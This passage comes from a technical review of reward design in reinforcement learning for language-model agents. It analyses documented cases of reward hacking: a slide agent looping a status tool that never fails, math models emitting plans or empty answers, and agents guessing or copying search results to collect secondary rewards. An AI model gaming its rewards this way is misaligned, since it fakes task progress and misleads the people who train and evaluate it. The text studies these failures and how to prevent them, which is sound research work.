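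Designers of language-model agents often accept these risks. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains agents to navigate websites, argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical because nobody knows the true potentials. This is a weak reason to abandon the formula, because its guarantee holds for any potential, even a poor one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* more sensibly recommends that designers either use the potential form or explicitly justify using something else.

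### The agent that made no slides

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to make business presentations. The agent has 14 tools, for tasks such as searching the web, writing an outline and creating slides, and at most 35 turns per presentation. Each presentation's quality is measured by a weighted average of six scores between 0 and 1. These cover, among other things, whether the slides display correctly, how a judge model rates their appearance, and how well a model can reconstruct the original brief from the slides alone.

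An episode typically takes 20 to 35 turns, and the quality of the deck is final only at the end. To show the agent which turns helped, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam defined a reward for every step. This reward is the change in deck quality, plus 0.01 if the action succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed, with 0.1 for successfully finishing the presentation.

They trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps on prompts from 48 expert demonstrations. Deck quality peaked at step 200 and then fell to zero, while the average training reward went on rising:

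| Model | Average training reward around that time | Deck quality | Presentations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.95 | 0.544 | 70.8% |
| Step 200 | −0.66 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| Step 300 | −0.38 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Step 1,000 | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0.0 | 0% |

By training step 1,000, the agent called a tool named review_deck on all 35 turns and made no slides. The tool reports on the state of the deck and always returns "success", even when the deck is empty. Each call earned a reward of 0.01, so the agent collected 0.35. The version from step 300 took two productive actions and then called the same tool for the remaining 33 turns.

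Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe their step reward as potential-based shaping, which would guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. The guarantee holds for the change in quality if there is no discounting. The changes add up to the final quality minus the starting quality, so the agent gains nothing by spoiling a slide and repairing it. But the guarantee does not cover the flat 0.01 bonus, which is never subtracted later, so a call that leaves the deck unchanged still earns 0.01 every time.

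Even so, the loop was far from optimal under this reward. The agent from step 200 used about 22 turns per presentation. If all its actions succeeded, an average episode would have earned about 0.724 + 0.1 + 22 × 0.01, or 1.04, three times as much as the loop. The flat bonus does change the best policy slightly, because an agent that has its deck ready by turn 22 can earn about 0.13 more by calling the status tool until its last turn and finishing on that turn. This small gain doesn't explain the total collapse, which happened because the loop was easy to reach and safe.

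A status call always earns 0.01. An attempt to make a slide loses 0.02 if it fails, and if it succeeds it earns 0.01 plus the improvement in quality, which is roughly 0.1 for one slide out of seven. On average, the attempt earns more on that turn than a status call if it succeeds more than about 23% of the time. Web searches and outlines compare less well with status calls because they add little or no quality until slides use them. A successful search can at best roughly match a status call on that turn, and a failed one scores lower.

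The small groups made caution more attractive. Each GRPO group here contained only two attempts, so after normalisation the better attempt has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between their rewards. An attempt at a slide that competes with a status call therefore gets +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and training favours it only if it succeeds more than half the time. The much larger gain from a successful slide makes no difference. When both attempts are status calls, their rewards are equal and both advantages are zero, so the agent learns nothing that could lead it out of the loop.

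The flat bonus may not have been used in training. In Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's outline of the training code, the program resets the environment for each attempt, then gives −2 for output it cannot parse, −1 for an action that fails, and the quality of the deck for an action that succeeds. The outline contains no 0.01 bonus. The recorded rewards fit the outline better than the formula, because their maximum never rises above 0.000. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute those zeros to successful status calls, each of which would have scored 0.01 under the formula.

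If the outline is accurate, the agent learned to call the status tool because the call always scored 0 while other actions risked −1. The 0.01 bonus explains the 0.35 that the agent collected in evaluation, but removing it would not have prevented the collapse. The comparison between 1.04 and 0.35 would also not reflect the rewards in training, although an action that produced a slide should still have scored above 0. Whether or not the outline is accurate, the main weakness is that the system penalises failed actions and the status call can never fail.

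Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the absence of a KL penalty, a term that reduces the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Their training limited how far each update could move the model, but not the total change over many updates. A KL penalty would have lowered the reward for putting nearly all the probability on one tool. But a status call would still have scored higher than a failed attempt, so the penalty might only have delayed the collapse. They did not repeat the run with a KL penalty, larger groups or a different bonus, so the experiment does not show how much each factor contributed.

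They recommend that tools which only report status should carry a penalty or earn less reward with each use. A small penalty would do little under the reward in the outline. With a penalty of 0.05, a status call would score −0.05, which is still higher than the −1 for a failed attempt, and in a group of two it would still get the full advantage of +1. Making the penalty for a failed attempt smaller than the penalty for a status call would remove the incentive to play safe, though it might also make the agent careless about errors.

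The collapse was easy to miss in the reward statistics. Around step 300 the rewards still varied widely, which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took as a sign of healthy diversity in the agent's behaviour. When they ran the agent, they found that the variation came from behaviour left over from the original model. Some attempts still failed in the old ways and scored −1 or worse, while the status calls scored 0. Their paper still recommends using reward curves alongside completion rates to judge convergence, although in this run the reward curve rose throughout the collapse and the problem was visible only in the completion rate.

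### Adding up scores for steps of reasoning

Step rewards cause a related problem when language models learn to solve mathematical problems. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, usually for correctness. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used one to train three Qwen2.5 models and compared two ways of combining the scores.

The standard method is to add up the step scores, as in any return. Twenty steps that score 0.9 each then total 18, while ten total 9, so the model gets more reward by writing more high-scoring steps. Unlike a potential, a step's score stays in the total after the model moves to the next step.

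Cheng and colleagues show the effect on one wrong answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three of its nine steps only restate the problem and plan the work, and they score between about 0.75 and 1. The other six carry out the solution, and several are wrong and have negative scores. The nine scores add up to 2.54, but the first three add up to 2.71, so the model would have received a higher total by stopping before it solved anything. Even though the answer was wrong, the update also makes the planning steps more likely, with advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 before any baseline is subtracted. Models trained this way learned to produce plans without solutions.

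Cheng and colleagues instead value a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding easy steps can no longer make up for an error. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. In practice they use a smooth approximation that gives low scores much more weight than high ones. Training with this approximation on the same wrong answer makes all nine steps less likely, and the first wrong step most of all.

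With summed scores, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. Also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum score instead, training was stable for at least 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3. Training on final answers alone reached 48.3 and needed about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

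But adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a model can protect its score by writing less. At training step 270, the model trained only on process scores began to give answers such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run without answer checking. They trace it to the process reward model, which processes text from left to right and scores a polite opening without information about whether a solution follows. The minimum makes this flaw more rewarding to exploit, since a single harmless sentence has no weak step to lower its score.

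The way the baseline handles length can add to the same pressure. In another version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline for every step, which penalised answers with more steps even when their overall scores were equal. The model learned to put its entire answer into one step, so the process reward model had no separate steps to check.

Cheng and colleagues combined the minimum with a check of the final answer on 800 of the 8,000 problems. This prevented the empty answers and produced the best average, 53.3. The balance between the two rewards still mattered. When they doubled the process rewards in a run with a different base model, training collapsed at step 365, only four steps after long, repetitive answers had begun to pass the answer check. Giving such answers no reward did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition measure could not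 detect.

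## Several metrics added into one reward

Cheng and colleagues had to balance two rewards. The same balance matters in any summed reward, because the agent has a limited number of steps, turns or tokens, and a point from one term counts as much as a point from any other. Training therefore moves the agent towards the terms that give the most points for the effort. Pan and colleagues treat wrong weights as a separate type of misspecification.

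### How measurement redirects effort

Economists studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Bonuses for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get better results but less of what the tests leave out. The model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to bonuses. Baker (1992) showed that paying employees based on imperfect measures of the employer's goal systematically distorts their effort.

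*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems. In its model, the designer cares about several qualities of the agent's work, each with a true weight w. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Effort on one quality improves only that quality, with diminishing returns. The evaluation measures some of these qualities and gives each measured one a reward weight r.

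The agent then behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the qualities, with these effective weights:

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's own values, which the agent may have picked up in earlier training. Wang and Huang define a quality's distortion index as its effective weight divided by its true weight. The index is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one.

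Suppose a coding agent's work has two qualities, passing the tests and being readable, each with a true weight of 1. Effort e on a quality produces √e of it, and the total effort available is 1. Under the best division, the last bit of effort brings the same return for both qualities. Effort on each is then proportional to the square of its effective weight. With the true weights, the agent would put 0.50 into each quality, for a total value of 1.41.

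Now suppose the evaluation measures only the tests, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are 1 for passing tests and 0.2 for readability. Their squares are 1 and 0.04, so the agent puts about 96% of its effort into the tests and 4% into readability. The true value falls to 1.18. With λ at 1, the agent would put no effort into readability, and the true value would be 1.00.

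The model also reproduces the fixed-wage solution. If the designer sets the reward weight on tests to zero, both effective weights are 0.2, the agent divides its effort equally again, and the value returns to 1.41. This works because the model's agent spends its whole budget regardless of the reward and already cares somewhat about both qualities. An untrained agent has neither property, so designers who train from scratch cannot use this solution.

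### Where the distortion index misleads

Wang and Huang propose that designers compute the index before deployment. Designers could estimate the reward weights from the reward model's gradients, and could estimate the true weights by asking experts or users. According to Wang and Huang's first corollary, the agent puts too much effort into a measured quality if its index is above 1 and too little if its index is below 1.

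The example contradicts this. If the reward weight on tests is 0.9 instead of 1, the index for tests is 0.92, which would mean that the agent neglects them. But the effective weights are 0.92 and 0.2, and the agent still puts about 0.95 of its effort into tests, when the ideal is 0.50. Even with a reward weight of 0.1, which gives an index of 0.28, it puts about 0.66 of its effort into tests.

The index for tests has to be compared with the index for readability, which is 0.2, not with 1. Only the ratios between the effective weights affect how the agent divides a fixed budget, so halving them all would leave its choices unchanged. In this example, any positive reward for tests draws too much effort to them.

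The corollary also fails in the other direction. Suppose three qualities each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation leaves out one and rewards the others with weights of 1.1 and 10. With λ still at 0.8, the quality with a reward weight of 1.1 has an index of 1.08, so by the corollary it should get too much effort. It actually gets about 0.02 of the budget, against an ideal of 0.33, because almost all the effort goes to the quality with a weight of 10.

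The corollary also states that a higher index means more effort, which holds only when the true weights are equal. A quality that matters three times as much as another can get more effort despite a slightly lower index. With the square-root output used here, the index does correctly rank qualities by their actual effort relative to their ideal effort. A designer could use it to find the most neglected qualities, but not to tell whether a particular measured quality gets too much or too little effort.

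Wang and Huang's main result still holds after these corrections. Unmeasured qualities have the lowest index, and they get less effort than in the ideal allocation whenever they get some effort in both. If an unmeasured quality gained effort, every measured quality would gain too, and the total would exceed the budget. This argument holds for any output function with diminishing returns.

### Whether the distortion is inevitable

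Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and that designers cannot correct it like a bug. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it assumes the evaluation completely ignores at least one quality.

They describe this assumption in terms of counting dimensions, arguing that an evaluator that returns a single overall score provides one dimension of feedback and so leaves almost everything else uncontrolled. But if the coding agent's score were the sum of its test results and the readability of its code, that single number would lead it to the ideal division of effort. A single score causes no distortion if it responds to every quality in the right proportion. Real judges never manage this perfectly, so some distortion is very likely, but the amount depends on the judge.

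The guaranteed loss can also be tiny. With λ at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the coding agent puts about 0.61 of its effort into tests and 0.39 into readability, and the true value is less than 1% below the ideal. The loss shrinks further when the same effort improves two qualities, as careful planning may do for correctness and readability. Wang and Huang accept this but reply that some loss remains unless every unmeasured quality is perfectly tied to a measured one.

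Their second theorem concerns agents with many tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with a hundred. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. The theorem counts every interaction equally, but a designer may care about only a few.

The model also leaves out the more striking cases of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without any useful work, as with the boat in the lagoon and the empty slide deck. When the model's agent works on the tests, the code does get better at passing them. The model therefore explains neglect of unmeasured qualities better than it explains exploits. Wang and Huang report no experiments and leave tests of their predictions to future work.

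### When the secondary reward is easier to earn

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem that arises even when every quality has its own reward. It considers a primary reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, and a secondary reward that is easier to earn, such as 1 for a short answer.

Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and it can either guess or work the problem out. Guesses are always short and are correct 10% of the time, so they earn 1.10 points on average. Worked solutions are correct 91% of the time, but only 10% are short, and all of those are correct, so they earn 1.01 points on average. The summed reward therefore favours guessing, which always earns at least one point, whereas working the problem out earns nothing 9% of the time.

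Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update leads to guessing in all cases of this kind, even if the model mostly works problems out at first. The result covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. The proof uses a simplified setting with three possible actions and fixed success rates, so it doesn't account for the model getting better at solving problems during training.

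Their experiments trained language models on mathematics problems with one of two secondary rewards. The first was for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The second was for final answers below zero, which imitates a faulty grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives the percentage of unseen problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct, for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

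| Training reward | Short answers, 1.7B | Short answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 secondary | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Only if both succeed | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Secondary only if correct | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

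When the rewards were added with equal weight and the secondary reward was for brevity, both models' responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a guess. When it was for negative answers, almost every answer was negative. The secondary reward also dominated on programming problems when it was given for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Around 98% of the smaller model's programs exited immediately, and it solved none of the problems.

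Reducing the secondary weight to 0.1 worked in only one of the four cases. It would have been enough in the guessing example, where a worked solution would then earn 0.83 and a guess 0.19. But on a problem that the model almost never solves, even a small secondary reward is worth more than the slim chance of a correct answer. GRPO makes this worse by rescaling the rewards within each group of attempts. Li and colleagues tried several weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the smaller model with the reward for negative answers. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but none prevented it.

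The most reliable rule was gating, which gives the secondary reward only when the answer is correct. Li and colleagues gave 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one, and 1 for a correct answer that also earned the secondary reward. In the guessing example, a guess would earn 0.10 and a worked solution about 0.51. Gating also kept some of the benefit of rewarding brevity. With gating, the larger model's responses averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 when trained on correctness alone, but it solved about five percentage points fewer problems.

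A gate must give the primary reward even when the secondary condition fails. A rule that gives reward only when both conditions hold can look similar in a specification, but it gives a correct long answer nothing, so the model gets no credit for solving a problem until it can also solve it briefly.

Li and colleagues designed these secondary rewards to be easy, so the collapses are probably more severe than most real ones. The 200-token limit was well below the length of a typical worked solution. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a looser limit of 4,000 tokens on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model got 55.4% right and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers. Training with GRPO on the sum of correctness and length rewards reduced overlong answers to 2.1%, but accuracy fell to 50.2%.

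Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the number of overlong answers, but lowering it to 0.25 clearly increased it. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, the share of overlong answers rose to 29.2% and AIME accuracy recovered to 53.3%. Accuracy did not improve on any of the four other benchmarks. The condition weakened the incentive to be brief but did little for correctness. When they also normalised each reward separately, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%.

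Even a harmless formatting reward can make a model focus less on correctness. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with rewards for format and correct answers. The models focused too much on format, which the paper classes as a kind of reward hacking, even though neither reward had a loophole of its own.

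### A search agent with five reward terms

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a less controlled case, in a book about training runs that went wrong. The agent was a four-billion-parameter language model that answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A reward for correct answers alone could not distinguish an agent that looked up the answer from one that guessed it from memory. Verma therefore combined five terms in a linear sum:

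| Term | What it measures | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Word overlap between the answer and a reference answer, from 0 to 1 | Adds |
| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Adds |
| Cost | Number of searches and turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similarity between search queries | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Malformed tool calls | Subtracts |

The training software passed the reward function only the transcript and the reference answer, so Verma's code had to compute the last four terms by parsing the tool calls and results in the transcript.

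Each of the four secondary terms affects the reward whether or not the answer is correct. An agent can score well on all of them by making one valid search and answering with words from the result, even if those words do not answer the question.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions, averaged over several datasets. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 while exact match had fallen to about 19.9%. Grounding was around 88% and the agent made about one search per question. Near step 1,302, training collapsed, and the agent produced very long outputs that were truncated. Verma doubled the maximum length in case truncation was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

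Verma places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but the recorded scores show it had begun by step 1,000. Verma also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, which does not fit one search per question. Searching once and copying from the result would explain the figures better, because that satisfies grounding with little penalty.

The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. Verma warns that early evaluations in the project used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives each dataset's result a margin of error of roughly ±16 percentage points. Averaging over several datasets only narrows that margin.

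Verma concludes that the structure of the reward caused the collapse and that changing the weights would only have moved the problem. The second collapse rules out the length limit as the only cause, but it does not show whether the reward's structure or other sources of instability were responsible. A later experiment suggests that these other sources also contributed.

### Making secondary rewards depend on correctness

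Verma's solution was to multiply the secondary terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = f1 + f1 · σ(f1) · aux

Here aux is the weighted sum of the four secondary terms, with the penalties counted as negative. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly with x. The gate, f1 · σ(f1), takes these values:

| F1 | Gate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 |
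| 1.0 | 0.731 |

If an answer has no words in common with the reference, the agent earns nothing for grounding. If it matches the reference completely, the secondary terms count at 73% of their weight. Most of this effect comes from multiplying by F1, since σ rises only from 0.5 to 0.731 as F1 goes from 0 to 1.

A smooth gate is better than a simple switch because it gives partial credit, so the secondary terms can still guide an agent whose answers are only partly right. Verma argues that it is better because it keeps the reward differentiable, but the policy gradient methods described earlier do not differentiate the reward. They only need its value for each sampled episode, and Li and colleagues trained successfully with a switch.

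Partial credit also allows some wrong answers to earn reward for grounding. Suppose the reference is "University of Oxford" and the agent answers "University of Cambridge". Two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67 and the gate is 0.44, about 60% of its maximum. The agent still collects more than half of the available grounding reward.

Even with the gate, the agent can still trade correctness for secondary reward. An answer with an F1 of 0.7 and an aux of 1 earns 1.17, while a perfect answer with an aux of 0 earns 1. A designer who wants correctness to come first has to cap aux as well as add the gate.

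### Where the gate fails

Gating helps only if the agent is sometimes right. If F1 is zero on almost every attempt, the gate rarely opens and the agent gets almost no reward to learn from. Verma recommends first training such an agent on worked examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

The gate also removes the penalties when F1 is zero. The reward is then zero regardless of how many searches the agent made or whether its tool calls were valid. The agent therefore gets no direct signal to avoid malformed calls in the attempts that may have failed because of them.

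If the penalties were outside the gate, a wrong answer would score zero with no searches and below zero after several. An agent that often fails could then learn not to search, much as the presentation agent learned to make status calls that could never fail.

Large penalties can give a correct answer a lower reward than a wrong one. With F1 at 1, the reward is 1 + 0.731 · aux, which is negative if aux falls below about −1.37. A completely wrong answer earns zero whatever its aux, so the agent would then score higher by answering incorrectly. If each search subtracted 0.1 from aux and the other terms were zero, the reward for a correct answer would become negative at the 14th search.

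The incentive goes wrong even before that point. When aux is below about −1.08, improving a nearly perfect answer to a perfect one lowers the reward, because it opens the gate to more of the penalty. At −1.2, for example, a perfect answer earns 0.12 and an answer with an F1 of 0.8 earns 0.14. Keeping aux at or above −1 would fix this, because a better answer would then always earn more for the same behaviour.

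### What happened when Verma removed parts of the reward

Verma reran training with different parts of the method removed. Four of these experiments changed the structure of the reward or the training method:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward F1 only | Excessive searching, then collapse; stopped near step 600 |
| Remove the gate and use a linear sum | Training survived, but performance was worse and declined |
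| Keep the gate but remove Clip-Cov | Training survived but was erratic, and performance worsened on questions needing several searches |
| Replace the adaptive gate with a constant | Rated worst of the structural changes |

Clip-Cov is a technique for keeping the model's output from becoming too predictable during training. The other three experiments apparently kept it, which may explain why training with the linear sum did not collapse this time, although it had in the original run. If so, the linear sum plausibly caused the accuracy to fall, but the collapse also required unstable training.

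The collapse with F1 alone shows that removing every secondary reward is not always safe. Verma's explanation is that a single reward can stop providing a training signal, which happens in GRPO when every attempt at a question has the same F1. Secondary rewards can still distinguish between these attempts, so the agent has something to learn from. With the gate, however, they can do this only when the answers are at least partly right.

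A reward based on F1 alone also doesn't penalise searching. Since an extra search may occasionally help, the number of searches can increase without any improvement in the answers. The search penalty was meant to prevent this.

The evidence for each individual term is much weaker. The experiment without grounding ran out of memory near step 618, and Verma paused the one without the cost penalty near step 250. The experiment without the redundancy penalty had not started. Verma calls grounding apparently essential, but an unfinished run gives little support for that.

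It is also unclear how much accuracy the gate added. Two evaluations of the best gated version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. The 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall in the original run. Verma's experiments support the gate mainly by comparing training behaviour. The controlled results from Li and colleagues are stronger evidence that gating protects correctness.

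### A gated reward for choosing the right tool

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used a gate to train a model that judges the work of other models. The judge receives a question and two long answers, and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before it picks the better answer. It earns 1 for the right choice, plus up to 0.5 for having selected suitable tools. A wrong choice earns nothing, whichever tools it used.

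When Hu and colleagues removed the gate and rewarded tool selection regardless of the final choice, the judge searched excessively in both training and evaluation. They attribute this to the judge still being rewarded for tools when its judgement was wrong. Doubling the weight on tools with the gate in place did not change accuracy by a statistically significant amount, which suggests the gate mattered more than the exact weight.

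Without any tool reward, the judge gave shorter responses, avoided its tools and became less accurate. Verma's agent instead searched too much when trained on correctness alone. One possible reason is that guessing works more often for the judge, which is right half the time if it picks between two answers at random. An agent that has to name a person or place is much less likely to succeed without looking it up.

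The gate is also weaker when the answer is easy to guess. The judge could select a suitable tool, ignore the results and pick one of the two answers at random. Without the gate, this tool use would add 0.5 to its reward every time. With the gate, it adds 0.5 only when the guess is right, or 0.25 on average. The gate therefore removes only half of this reward, though it would remove nearly all of it if the question had hundreds of possible answers.

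## How normalising rewards magnifies a small term

Designers often give a secondary reward a small weight so that it cannot compete with the main one. Under GRPO, the size of that weight sometimes makes no difference. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

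The division puts every group on the same scale, so a group whose rewards differ by ten points and a group whose rewards differ by a hundredth of a point get advantages of about the same size.

Suppose an agent earns 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a shaping reward multiplied by a coefficient of 0.1. Four attempts all fail, and their shaping rewards before multiplication total 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The task reward is 0 for all of them, so the shaping reward supplies all the variation:

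| Shaping total | Advantage, coefficient 0.1 | Advantage, coefficient 0.01 | Without division, 0.1 | Without division, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.03 | −0.003 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

A coefficient ten times smaller makes the differences ten times smaller, but it does the same to the standard deviation. For a shaping total s and a coefficient λ, the λ cancels:

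λ(s − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

Training software adds a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In this example, that constant would not halve the advantages until the coefficient fell to about 0.0000045.

If the last attempt succeeds and the coefficient is 0.1, the rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 10.08, and the advantages are −0.582, −0.577, −0.573 and 1.73. The shaping reward separates the failed attempts by less than 0.01. The coefficient therefore keeps the influence of shaping small in groups with both successes and failures, but loses its effect when all attempts succeed or all fail. Groups in which every attempt fails are most common on hard tasks early in training, which is also where designers are most likely to add shaping.

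Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for groups in which all the answers agree, and show that it generally does not occur in mixed groups. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the division also sets a minimum level of random error in the update. Other things being equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so groups with almost no real differences between attempts give the noisiest updates.

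### An agent rewarded for predicting what it will see

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang (2026) studied how this affects agents in practice. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to minimise surprise doesn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent has at most 50 steps, earns 10 for success and 0 for failure, and loses 0.1 for each invalid action. On every step it also predicts some features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it will see any objects. A program compares the prediction with what the agent then observes and scores its accuracy from 0 to 1. The agent's shaping reward is 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step.

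The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy does not apply to this reward, because the accuracy depends on the agent's own predictions as well as on the state of the environment. The reward looks safe because the changes in accuracy largely cancel over an episode, as in potential-based shaping, so they can alter the return by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

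Wang's study comprises 74 training runs of Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Three runs were unfinished when the paper appeared. Wang published coded records of the predicted outcomes before runs completed, so readers can check the predictions against the results.

All eleven runs that kept this reward under ordinary division by the group's standard deviation collapsed. The count leaves out a synthetic environment in which agents hardly ever succeeded anyway. In ALFWorld, the collapse took a similar course at each model size:

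| Model | Best success rate in the early rise | Decline begins | First evaluation with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | No sustained rise | Steps 15–20 | Step 30 |
| 4B | 34.4% | About step 45 | Step 85 |
| 8B | 40.6% | About step 48 | Step 65 |

By the end, the agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. Wang replayed 12 episodes with a collapsed 1.7B agent and 12 with a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode on average, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so it would have looked better to an engineer who monitored only output format.

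Wang predicted that the weakest model would collapse first and the strongest last, but the 8B model collapsed before the 4B one. Wang then proposed that learning the task competes with learning to be predictable, and that a larger model does both faster.

### How the collapse feeds itself

The software in these experiments treated each step as a separate sample and calculated the mean and standard deviation over every step of all four attempts, up to 200 values. The limit on the total shaping reward therefore offered no protection, because the calculation used the individual changes in accuracy, not their sum. Those changes kept varying as long as the agent moved between more and less predictable places.

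A larger pool also allows larger advantages. With four values, no advantage can reach 2, but with 200 it can reach about 14. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with around 0.1 without the division.

When every attempt in a group fails, these magnified differences in prediction reward dominate the update. Training makes the agent more predictable, so it stays in familiar places and completes fewer tasks. More groups then fail entirely, which gives the prediction reward even more influence. In a run with groups of eight attempts, the share of all-failure groups rose from roughly 50–60% to 100% and stayed there. In the healthy runs, it fell to about 25%.

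A smaller coefficient did not help, as expected from the arithmetic. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the agents finished with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. However, the penalty for invalid actions stayed at 0.1 throughout, and if it had supplied most of the variation, the coefficient would not have mattered either. Wang did not record how much each term contributed, but the baseline runs had the same penalty and none collapsed, so the penalty alone cannot have caused the collapse.

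Larger groups did not reliably help. With 4, 8 and 16 attempts per group, success first reached zero at steps 85, 135 and 80, respectively. The training method mattered more. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps, still divides by the group's standard deviation, and it collapsed as well. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ do not divide by a group's own standard deviation, and they did not collapse with the same prediction reward. REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of tasks, so small differences among failures stay small as long as some tasks in the batch succeed.

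The prediction reward also failed in WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a small product catalogue, the agent succeeded 1.0% of the time with the reward and 60.4% without it. WebShop gives partial scores, so the cause was not groups in which every attempt scores exactly zero. Wang argues that differences in prediction reward can also dominate when task scores are close together.

Wang tried other signals to find out what makes one dangerous. Rewarding the agent with random numbers that varied as much as the prediction reward cut success in ALFWorld to 23.4%, but success did not get stuck at zero, presumably because the agent could not learn to control the numbers. An agent rewarded for reporting confidence reported high confidence almost from the start, so the reward soon stopped varying and caused no collapse. A reward only for increases in accuracy should also have faded as the agent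 mastered the predictions, but average accuracy levelled off at 0.92 and individual scores kept fluctuating. The agent therefore kept earning the reward, and success ended at 28.1%. Every collapse caused by the reward involved variation that the agent could control, but Wang also found cases where such variation did only moderate harm.

### What prevented the collapse

Wang evaluated each run on 32 episodes at a time during training and averaged the last six evaluations. Wang later tested many of the final agents on the same 140 games. The results for the 4B model were:

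| Training setup | End of training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward (baseline) | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, ordinary GRPO | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Drop groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Normalise the prediction reward separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Withdraw the prediction reward early | 40.1% | Not tested |

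Removing the division worked best and required changing only one setting. The agent's predictions did not become perfect, and the agent performed about as well as one trained without the prediction reward.

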